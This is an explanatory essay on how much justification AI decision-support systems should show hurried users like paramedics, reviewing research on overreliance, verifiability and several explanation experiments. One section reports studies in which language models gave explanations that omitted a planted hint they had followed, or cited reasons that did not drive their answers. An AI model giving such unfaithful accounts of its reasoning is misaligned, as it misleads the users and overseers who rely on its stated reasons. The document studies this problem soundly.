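# How much justification AI systems should give when recommending actions to time-pressed users

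## What a justification is and what it costs a hurried user

AI systems can recommend actions to people who have very little time to decide, such as emergency doctors, pilots and ambulance crews. A recommendation states what the user should do or decide. The system can show it alone, as a bare recommendation, or add a justification, which is the set of reasons the system gives for it (often called a "rationale" or "explanation"). Designers have to choose how much justification to show. Reasons can help a user catch bad advice, but they take time to read and can also make bad advice more convincing.

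Take an invented case. A paramedic is treating a man of 58 who has chest pain and may be having a heart attack. Aspirin is the usual first drug, because it slows the clotting that blocks the artery. An AI advisor with access to the man's medical record puts a warning on the paramedic's screen. In the shortest version the warning is "Do not give aspirin." Another version adds one line: "The record lists an allergy to it." The longest version argues the case:

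> Do not give aspirin. The record lists an aspirin allergy, dated 2019, after an episode of wheezing. The patient also has asthma and nasal polyps, and people with both are more likely to react to aspirin with a severe narrowing of the airways. Aspirin lowers the risk of death in a heart attack, but the hospital is eleven minutes away and can give a different anti-clotting drug. The danger of a reaction in a moving ambulance therefore outweighs the benefit of treating now.

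At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, the bare recommendation takes one second to read, the version with one added line about three, and the argument more than twenty. Reading also occupies the user's eyes. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians and listed the technology they use on a call. Nearly all of it requires the clinicians' eyes and hands, which they also need for treating the patient. Four of the clinicians worried that AI would take too long in the field, especially if they had to check its output against another source. A reason therefore takes time to check as well as to read.

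Simple systems similar to this advisor already exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug-allergy notifications as an example in its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients' care.

### Following advice, rightly and wrongly

Hou and colleagues interviewed clinicians, and one use of AI that emerged was double-checking a drug and its dose. But the interviewers had asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was always right. The paramedic could follow such an AI's recommendations every time without seeing the reasons, which would be useful only for learning or for records. Real advisors make mistakes, so it matters which recommendations the paramedic follows.

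Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's recommendation, whereas trust is an attitude. A paramedic can distrust the AI and still follow its advice to withhold the aspirin, because there is no time to check it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that studies of trust in AI often collect people's ratings without observing whether they act on the advice. Findings about trust may therefore not apply to reliance.

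Suppose the allergy entry belongs to another patient with the same name, and the man can safely take aspirin. If the paramedic withholds it anyway, that is overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. If the allergy is real and the paramedic gives the aspirin, that is underreliance, or rejecting the AI when it is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure error recovery as the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects and replaces with the correct one. Rejecting the wrong answer is enough when the choice is yes or no, as with the aspirin, but a paramedic who rightly doubts a recommended dose can still pick another wrong one.

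All of these terms classify reliance by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance. The distinction matters for blame as well as measurement, because a paramedic who follows a usually reliable advisor that they cannot check may have a sensible policy and still harm a particular patient.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that people may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. The paramedic would do this by withholding the drug from a man who has just said that he takes aspirin every morning. The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt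 appeared). According to its guidance, urgency makes the bias worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. A justification can only help against errors of commission, because when the advisor misses a real allergy and shows nothing, there is no recommendation to justify.

### What a justification can contain

The long version of the warning mixes different kinds of material. Some of it is evidence about the case, such as the allergy entry, the asthma and the polyps. Gaps in the evidence also belong in this category. The FDA recommends that the software show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as missing or corrupted input data. A notice that the advisor had matched the man to a record by name alone would be this kind of evidence, and in the mistaken-identity case it would be more useful than everything else on the screen.

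Other sentences are steps in an argument that connects the evidence to the recommendation. One step is that people with asthma and polyps are more likely to react badly to aspirin, and another is that the danger outweighs the benefit. The paramedic needs medical knowledge to judge these steps and cannot do so just by looking at the patient. A justification can compress evidence and argument into a few words. Hou and colleagues give this example: "Elevated lactate + hypotension + fever consistent with sepsis". It lists three findings and takes a single step to a diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

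The advisor could also state its confidence, say 90%. This number is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the recommendations it marks at 90% prove right. Checking this requires a track record from many cases, showing how often the system's past recommendations were right and for what sort of patients. The paramedic can use that track record to judge how far to rely on allergy warnings in general, but not to determine whether this man's medical record is correct.

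Evidence has an advantage over the rest, because the paramedic can often check it on the spot. A reason is checkable if the user can test it against evidence at hand faster than they could solve the problem themselves. This follows Fok and Weld, who argue that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their example, an AI answers whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to its exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in a time that grows with the path's length, whereas solving the maze may mean searching all of it. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of hard problems in computer science, such as deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Deciding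 this can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring takes one pass over the connections.

Like the drawn path, the allergy line is quick to check. In a few seconds the paramedic can open the record, look for a medical bracelet or ask the man, whereas working out from scratch whether aspirin is safe means taking a history. But a failed check does not show that the recommendation is wrong, just as a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. If the allergy entry turns out to be another patient's, the man may still have a bleeding ulcer that rules out aspirin. A genuine entry can also mislead if it records an upset stomach as an allergy. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a spectrum that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. The claim that the danger outweighs the benefit lies near the unverifiable end, since the paramedic could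 test it only by weighing them again.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

A reason can be true yet have played no part in producing the system's output. For example, the advisor may have warned against aspirin because of a mistaken phrase in the dispatcher's notes, and cited the allergy only because such warnings usually do. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. The problem is acute for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because they write fluent reasons for almost anything. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out step by step, can persuade people even when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

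*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one test, each model answered and gave up to five reasoning steps, each tied to a phrase from the question. The researchers then blanked out these phrases one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In another test, they added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half.

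The hint test is the stronger evidence because the researchers had planted the cause themselves and could see that the explanations left it out. The removal test is harder to interpret, because a medical case often contains several signs of the same disease, and a sound reasoner who loses one of them should still give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps misses such interactions. The same problem applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, in which Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and 150 exam questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time, or about 21% where the model had been right and 40% where it had been wrong. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models take shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. Spare evidence in the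 easier questions could produce the same pattern.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites work in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. This gives little reassurance about the aspirin warning, which takes one lookup and probably no written reasoning.

The paramedic cannot tell at the bedside whether the stated reason is what moved the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what an explanation states but not why the model stated it. Finding out why requires an intervention, as in the two removal tests. But the paramedic can confirm the allergy, and if it is real, the aspirin should not be given, whatever moved the model. Fok and Weld call faithfulness largely irrelevant to single decisions, though they grant that it may help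 people debug a system or predict its behavior on new cases. Their view seems right when the user can check the stated reason. When the advisor merely asserts that it has weighed the danger against the benefit, and the paramedic cannot redo the weighing, the assertion is useful only if such a weighing actually shaped the output.

### Kinds of hurry, and when the reasons can come

A user is under time pressure when delay leaves them worse off or a deadline cuts their thinking short. How much twenty seconds of reading matters depends on which kind of pressure they face.

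When a decision has a hard deadline, reading a justification does little harm if the user finishes in time. If an ambulance is eleven minutes from the hospital, where doctors will take over the decision, the paramedic can still use a reason that takes ten minutes to read, but not one that takes twelve. In other cases, harm grows with delay. Heart muscle keeps dying while an artery is blocked, so every second of reading does some harm, even if only a little. When there are many decisions to make, time spent on one is taken from the others. Hou and colleagues describe ambulance work as having high "decision density", meaning many decisions per unit of time. Twenty seconds on one warning may do no harm, but thirty such warnings take ten minutes from the paramedic's other tasks or patients. A hospital pharmacist clearing a list of alerts can face this pressure even when there is no emergency.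 Whether reading is worth the time depends on how often it turns a wrong decision into a right one, and on how valuable that correction is.

Users can read general material before an emergency, either in training or on the way. One paramedic told Hou and colleagues of looking up protocols on the drive to a call. Under the FDA guidance, the software or its labelling should describe the system's methods, data and validation results, while facts about the individual patient belong in the output. Training can't cover the man's allergy, so that fact has to come with the recommendation if it is to affect the decision.

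Reasons given afterwards come too late to affect the decision about this patient's aspirin, but they can lead someone to correct a faulty record, and the paramedic can learn from them which warnings to double-check. Ambulance crews already postpone reasons among themselves. When a partner's attitude suddenly changes, one paramedic told Hou and colleagues, "you don't have to know why"; you go along and figure it out later. But only some crews talk a call over afterwards, so a justification held until the debrief may never reach anyone.

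Deciding how much justification to give a hurried user therefore means deciding whether to give reasons at all, how many to give, in what form, and when. These questions can have different answers for a single warning. For example, the advisor's makers might teach paramedics its track record during training, put the allergy line next to the warning, and show the full argument only to those who ask for it.

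## When reading the reasons is worth the time

A paramedic who sees the long aspirin warning can read all of it, or read the first sentence and act on it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe two strategies for such decisions. People can engage with the problem, by solving it unaided or checking the AI's answer, or they can accept the answer without checking. Accepting it takes almost no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. On this account, people weigh the effort of each strategy against the value of getting the decision right, mostly without noticing, and choose the one that seems more worthwhile.

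If that is true, an explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or increased it, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that those explanations didn't make checking easier. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate ingredient by ingredient. To check the explanation, people had to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is about as hard as guessing the total.

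### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 online workers, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Whenever the AI explained a wrong answer, the path it showed went through a wall, so a careful check would expose the error. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

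The first study (340 people) varied the size of the maze. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. Among those who saw only the exit, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on the hardest ones, with 50 squares to a side, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

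In the second study, another 170 people received the path in words ("left, up, right, up..."), and the researchers compared them with the people who had seen it highlighted in the first study. On medium and hard mazes, the written directions led to more overreliance than the highlighting did, and were no better than giving no explanation. Both formats described the same route, so the difference came from the effort of tracing it. An advisor that gives its reasons in prose may therefore fail to reduce overreliance if those reasons take too much effort to check.

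In a small exploratory study, 31 new participants saw explanations designed to make mistakes obvious. For 16, the highlighting stopped where the path hit a wall, and for the other 15, it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but few real advisors could offer such a display. A system that can mark exactly where its answer fails could usually have withheld the answer.

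In the fourth study, 114 people worked on hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and fifty cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher. In the fifth study, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for less. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point at which people were indifferent between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

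These results mostly fit the account, with some exceptions. The researchers had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance on medium mazes, and when it did not, they suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. They had also stopped two earlier studies early, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, because the effects looked small. They similarly suggested that even the five-paragraph passages were easy to skim. That may well be right, but the account is difficult to refute if researchers only learn afterwards whether a task was hard enough. The fifth study also complicates the account. People paid extra for the path on medium mazes, where it had not clearly reduced overreliance, so an explanation can evidently save effort without catching more errors. The participants were also solving low-stakes puzzles, with no emergency to attend to.

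### When a reason is quick to check

Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of experiments. They tabulated 29 comparisons from 25 papers and looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five comparisons in which the explanation let people verify the answer showed it. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three comparisons people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. This pattern is striking, but it is weak as a test of Fok and Weld's theory because they judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, when the results were already public.

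Most of the failed explanations listed the features that had most influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age or the key words in a review. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such lists rarely help. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, and then the list looks fine. It can also be right for a bad reason. A user who notices the flaw may then reject a correct answer, or at best must solve the problem from scratch. If the aspirin advisor listed "age, asthma, chest pain" as its main influences, the paramedic could confirm all three and still not know whether to give the drug.

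A reason must also answer the question the user faces. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three usable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. Showing a path to the recommended exit helps little, because another exit might be closer. They expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each one. Similarly, a doctor choosing between three drugs may need a reason against each of the two that the AI rejected, which makes the justification longer.

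When checking is easy and reliable, even a poor advisor doesn't reduce accuracy. In another of their examples, an AI labels images correctly only 10% of the time, but a person can always tell from its explanations whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the correct tenth and solves the rest unaided, reaching 82%. But this person has to check ten answers to find one worth using, so a hurried user might sensibly switch the advisor off.

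*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, seems to contradict the maze results. It found that explanations based on features reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The title suggests how to reconcile the two. A bigger maze takes much longer to solve, but anyone can still check a solution by tracing the path. When a decision is hard because the user lacks knowledge, the user cannot judge the explanation either. The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends on how much easier it makes checking the answer than finding it. In a 2023 article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos observes that developers have few techniques for making answers easier to check than to find, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

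### An illustrative rule

A simple rule can make the trade-off concrete. It is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented. The user should read the reasons if

(1 − p) · r · L − p · f · M > c · t

Here p is the chance that the advice is right. If the advice is wrong, reading the reasons adds r to the user's chance of catching the error, which avoids a loss of L. If the advice is right, reading the reasons has a chance f of leading the user to reject it, which causes a loss of M. For example, a paramedic might reject correct advice after finding the argument about nasal polyps far-fetched. Reading takes t seconds, and each second of delay causes a loss of c.

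Suppose that the advice is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and that a wrong decision costs 100 in either direction (L = M = 100). A full rationale takes 20 seconds to read, with r = 0.6 and f = 0.02. A single line takes 3 seconds, with r = 0.3 and f = 0.01. Before counting time, the full rationale is worth 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 and the single line 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. Subtracting the cost of the time gives these net values:

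| Cost per second | Full rationale | One line | Bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **3.2** | 1.95 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.8 | **1.2** | 0 |
| 1 | −15.8 | −0.9 | **0** |

With these numbers, the full rationale is best when a second of the user's time is worth less than about 0.12, the single line is best between about 0.12 and 0.7, and the bare recommendation is best above that. The single line provides half the benefit of the full rationale in less than a sixth of the time, so it needs to provide much less benefit than the rest of the justification to be worth reading. A longer text can be worth reading and still be a worse choice than a shorter one. If a second is worth 0.15, reading the full rationale has a net benefit of 1.2, compared with 0 for reading nothing, but reading the single line has a net benefit of 1.65.

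The accuracy of the advice matters as much as the user's haste. If the advice were right 99% of the time, both versions would do more harm than good even if reading took no time, because users would lose more by rejecting good advice than they would gain by catching the few errors. The break-even accuracy is about 97%, but it depends heavily on f, which should be close to zero for a reason as easy to confirm as an allergy. With f at zero and accuracy at 99%, the single line is worth 0.3, which justifies three seconds of reading only if each second is worth less than 0.1.

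*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a similar condition for workers who hand a task to an AI and then decide how carefully to check its output. In the paper's model, the value of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times the benefit of redoing the task, minus the cost of the check. The benefit is net of the effort of redoing the work, which the rule above leaves implicit in L. For example, a paramedic who rejects the aspirin warning still has to work out whether aspirin is safe. The model has no equivalent of f, because its workers never reject a correct answer.

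The paper shows that a small change in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. For example, someone who becomes slightly less efficient at a task may switch from doing it by hand to accepting the AI's output unchecked. An extension gives the worker a fixed time budget, which resembles a hard deadline more than the steady cost c does. The budget can rule out both manual work and thorough checking, so the worker has to delegate with a light check or none.

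In their model, even a perfectly rational user can read too little. An employer usually loses more from an error than the worker does. Suppose the hospital in the example above bears the full loss of 100, but its pharmacist feels only 40 of it. If each second of reading counts as a loss of 0.3, the single line is worth 1.2 to the hospital but −0.06 to the pharmacist, who therefore skips it.

### How well the numbers hold up

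The rule treats r as a fixed property of the text, but a hurried reader may skim. If the paramedic spends five seconds on the full rationale instead of twenty, r might fall from 0.6 to 0.1 while f stays at 0.02. Reading would then be worth −0.8, even before counting the time it takes. Haste can therefore make a long justification worse both by making each second matter more and by reducing what the reader gets from it. Experiments are needed to measure how much time pressure changes people's decisions.

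Careful checking can also achieve less than the invented figure of 0.6 suggests. Huang and colleagues apply their model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI. They infer that checking took up about nine-tenths of the clinician's time with the AI but caught only 9% of its errors. They use this example to illustrate how to fit the model, and they assume that the clinician never overturned a correct answer. If the clinician did overturn any, the share of errors caught must have been higher than 9%.

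A persuasive justification can make r negative by leading users to accept bad advice they would otherwise have doubted. It can also make f negative by stopping them from rejecting good advice. Suppose a fluent rationale makes people ten percentage points less likely to reject any recommendation, right or wrong. If the advice is right 90% of the time, then for every 100 recommendations, people accept one more bad one and nine more good ones. The rule then favours the rationale, although it has not helped anyone tell good advice from bad. Fok and Weld question whether people provide any meaningful oversight if explanations have merely led them to defer to a more accurate AI. If deference is the aim, a bare recommendation and an instruction to follow it would take less time.

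Users also seldom know p. Steyvers and colleagues (2024) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers when they see its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A justification's length can thus distort the estimate of p that users need to decide whether to read it. In the worked example, a user who believes the advisor is right 98% of the time would ignore the full rationale even with time to spare, although at the true rate of 90% it is well worth reading. Users may do better with narrower knowledge. Fok and Weld give the example of someone who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms, and so accepts its positive findings and scrutinises only the negative ones.

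### Anchoring as an objection

People may anchor on an AI's recommendation instead of weighing costs and benefits. Anchoring was shown in the 1970s by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen, even a random one. Similarly, a paramedic who reads "Do not give aspirin" could lean towards withholding it before reaching the reasons.

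*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) expresses this mathematically. Suppose the paramedic's own evidence favours giving aspirin by four to one, while the AI's advice, weighted correctly, favours withholding it by three to one. A rational person multiplies these odds and gives the aspirin, at four to three. In the model, an anchored person raises the odds from the AI's advice to a power greater than one. If the power is two, the three becomes nine, and the paramedic withholds the aspirin at nine to four. More reasons from the AI would not correct this error, which comes from giving its output too much weight.

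However, staying close to the AI's answer is not always a bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with an AI. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but the predictions they then showed them were right only 58% of the time. Some of that agreement may have been a reasonable response to false information.

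Anchoring may even result from people weighing time against accuracy, though it seems to be evidence that they don't. Adjusting away from a first answer takes time, and a person may stop when further thought no longer seems worthwhile. *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) separately varied the penalties for delay and error in a number-estimation task. People adjusted less when the penalty for delay was high and more when the penalty for error was high. The experiment by Rastogi and colleagues is consistent with this, since participants disagreed with planted errors more often when they had longer to think. For a paramedic, delay and error are both harmful, so the two effects work against each other.

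This defence relies on a disputed mechanism. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that people move steadily away from an anchor and stop too soon. If they do not, anchoring needs another explanation, although it could still depend on the effort required and the consequences of errors. Together, the maze studies and the estimation experiments support a modest version of Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which people put in more effort when checking is easier or errors have worse consequences. The studies do not show that people put in the right amount of effort, which would require people to know p, r and f.

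### Using the rule in design

The rule can guide a designer even if no user follows it. The designer can take p from the advisor's track record and measure the other quantities in a trial. Some users would see bare recommendations, some a one-line reason and some a full rationale, with a few deliberate errors mixed in and realistic demands on their time. The measured values of r and f would then reflect any skimming, persuasion or anchoring. For very short reasons, the designer has to make the decision anyway, because a paramedic who glances at "The record lists an allergy to it" has read the sentence before deciding whether to read it.

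*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes software for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems in the 1990s. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, continuing could destroy the Shuttle and stopping early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' screens were crowded with readings. To decide whether to display another, the software compares the best action with and without it, and weighs any improvement against the harm from the time taken to read it, so a reading that would not change the action has no value, even if it is relevant.

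That calculation assumes an expert who draws the right conclusion from the data. For less experienced users, Horvitz and Barry replace the ideal action with a prediction of what the person would do, using models they built with the engineers' trainers. This gives the same answer to the anchoring objection, because the display can allow for a user's errors without expecting the user to calculate. Horvitz and Barry report that engineers were enthusiastic, but give no measurements of whether decisions improved.

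Their method is limited as a way to catch the computer's mistakes, because the computer uses its own model to decide what is worth showing. If the aspirin advisor matched the patient to the wrong medical record but calculated that the match was correct, it would assign no value to a note explaining that it had matched him by name alone. Horvitz and Barry listed errors in the underlying model as a problem still to solve. A designer therefore needs evidence from outside the system about where it tends to fail.

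Designers can also vary how much effort they ask of users in each case. Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds for predictions in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the others. Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but people more often rejected the AI's predictions when it was both unsure and wrong. An advisor could likewise give more reasons when its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence is well calibrated, since an advisor that is confidently wrong would give the least justification in the cases where users especially need it.

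The hardest thing for a designer to estimate is how much a second of delay matters. The makers of the aspirin advisor cannot tell whether a paramedic is alone with a patient whose heart is about to stop or sitting beside a stable one in traffic. Only the paramedic knows how much the next twenty seconds matter, so the makers can set a typical value for each type of warning and let the paramedic open the full argument on request.

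## Experiments on whether reasons improve decisions

The harm caused by each second of delay varies between emergencies, but researchers can measure how reasons affect decisions without putting participants under time pressure. They show some people a recommendation alone and others a recommendation with a justification, then score the decisions against a correct answer or the verdict of an expert panel. From the results they can estimate two terms in the rule above: r, the extra errors that people catch by reading the reasons, and f, the extra good advice that they wrongly reject. If reasons do not help people who have time to read them, they are unlikely to help time-pressed users such as paramedics.

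In most of these experiments, reasons changed accuracy little or not at all. In one, they raised it by 24 percentage points.

### Visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with university students in technical subjects. In the first, 27 students worked on RAVEN matrices, puzzles that show a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The students first answered each puzzle alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its reasons. Some reasons were a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model. Others were heatmaps from a specialised image model, marking the parts of the puzzle that had most affected its output.

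The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% when they worked alone to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they read its reasons. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the reasons. The reasons made the students more confident without making them more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were correct about a third of the time both before and after reading its reasons.

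By the time the reasons appeared, the students had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing everything at once. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI. The other four saw its answer, either alone or with written reasons, a heatmap, or a list of probabilities for the eight candidates. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students without it scored 24.6%, and the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

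Error recovery varied more. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers from the AI. Those who saw written reasons rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for those who saw probabilities. If the formats were equally good, differences this large across the four groups with AI would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time (p = .055), just above the usual 5% threshold.

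The groups also saw different errors. One group saw Claude's answers with written reasons, and the other saw the image model's answers with probabilities. The researchers picked each group's puzzles separately so that the AI would always be right on six. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to spot. The experiment provides weak evidence that written reasons hide errors, and none that they expose them.

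Cohen and colleagues calculated that a rule requiring no reading would have scored 69.5%, higher than any of the groups. The rule took the image model's answer when the model's top two probabilities were more than ten points apart, and otherwise kept the student's. The calculation used the responses of the students who had seen the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues have not tested the rule on new people.

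### Law-school questions

In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI was again right on six. Students who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw reasons written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%. Students given reasons written by human experts scored 55.5%, and those given probabilities scored 47.0%. Following the AI on every question would have scored 60%, and only the group with ChatGPT-5's reasons did better.

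These reasons appeared to help students both accept the AI's right answers and correct its errors. Students accepted 89.2% of the right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw the answer alone, and corrected 47.5% of the errors, compared with 27.5%. The improvement in correcting errors is less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the paper reports identical test statistics for both, which looks like a copying error. Even with the best support, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

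Text may have helped here, and not with the puzzles, because students could easily check the reasons against the passage. Suppose the AI dismisses an option because it is about all doctors, while the argument in the question concerns only surgeons. The student can look back at the passage and see whether that is true. To use a sentence about how the shapes in a matrix puzzle change from panel to panel, the student has to count triangles and then picture the missing panel. In the maze experiments, too, a route described in words helped less than the same route drawn on the maze. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that turning words back into shapes takes extra mental effort.

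But the experiments differed in other ways. The researchers asked Claude for three or four lines on the logic of its chosen answer to each puzzle, but asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options in an LSAT question. A student who doubted the AI's LSAT answer could therefore read about every alternative, which is close to what Fok and Weld expected people to need when they choose among several options. The models differed too, and Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers supplied the counts.

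The experts' reasons were also short and concerned the same kind of verbal question, but accuracy was 17 points lower with them than with ChatGPT-5's reasons. So being easy to compare with a passage of text can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the possible causes.

### Reasons that people can confirm but not use

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to make predictions with help from the language model GPT-4o, whose own predictions were right about 70% of the time. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, using census details such as age, education and marital status. The other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, using details such as study time and the parents'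 education. Participants could check the facts in the explanations they were given, but those facts did not settle the answer. For example, an explanation might point out that a student had never failed a class, which the participant could confirm in the table of details, but many such students eventually fail one.

One group on each task saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation from GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, all of similar length. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and none of the explanations improved it over the prediction alone. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive.

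The explanations increased reliance on the predictions. The increase was clearest for the neutral version and smaller for the most extreme one, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated the right predictions from the wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations weakened this tendency, because much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

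Participants also took longest to answer after the extremely persuasive text, and the recorded times understate the delay. The explanation appeared word by word, and the timer started only once the whole text was on the screen. When participants saw only a prediction, the timer started as soon as it appeared. The pauses between words averaged about a sixteenth of a second, so a 100-word text would have taken roughly six seconds to appear. Those unrecorded seconds would be part of the delay for someone using the aspirin advisor.

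### Following the AI more often

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did find a small gain in accuracy. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and received advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

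Reasons raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, increasing the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 65%. The result is borderline. The researchers had predicted an improvement, so they tested only for an improvement (p = .025). A test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The gain came from people following the AI more often. With reasons, they accepted 74.6% of the right recommendations, compared with 69.9% without reasons. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was right more often than the participants were, almost anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores. Someone who accepted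 its advice on every listing would have scored 75%, compared with 66.9% for the best group.

Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. When these verdicts agreed, participants who saw them accepted 80.0% of the right recommendations, compared with 70.8% among those who did not. But they rejected only 25.0% of the wrong ones, compared with 37.5%. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was no more accurate on those listings than on the rest. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made no difference.

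All the verdicts came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. An aspirin warning that cited both a hospital record and a pharmacy record would have a similar weakness if the pharmacy had copied its entry from the hospital. In real systems, conflict between sources may well be a sign of error. The participants could not learn whether it was, since the interface did not explain what a conflict meant and they never found out which of their answers were right.

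Three of the experiments provide enough detail to estimate r and f for written or visual reasons:

| Experiment | r: extra errors corrected | f: extra good advice rejected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, reasons shown last | 0.00 | 0.03 | −1.0 points |
| Law-school questions | 0.20 | −0.27 | +24.0 points |
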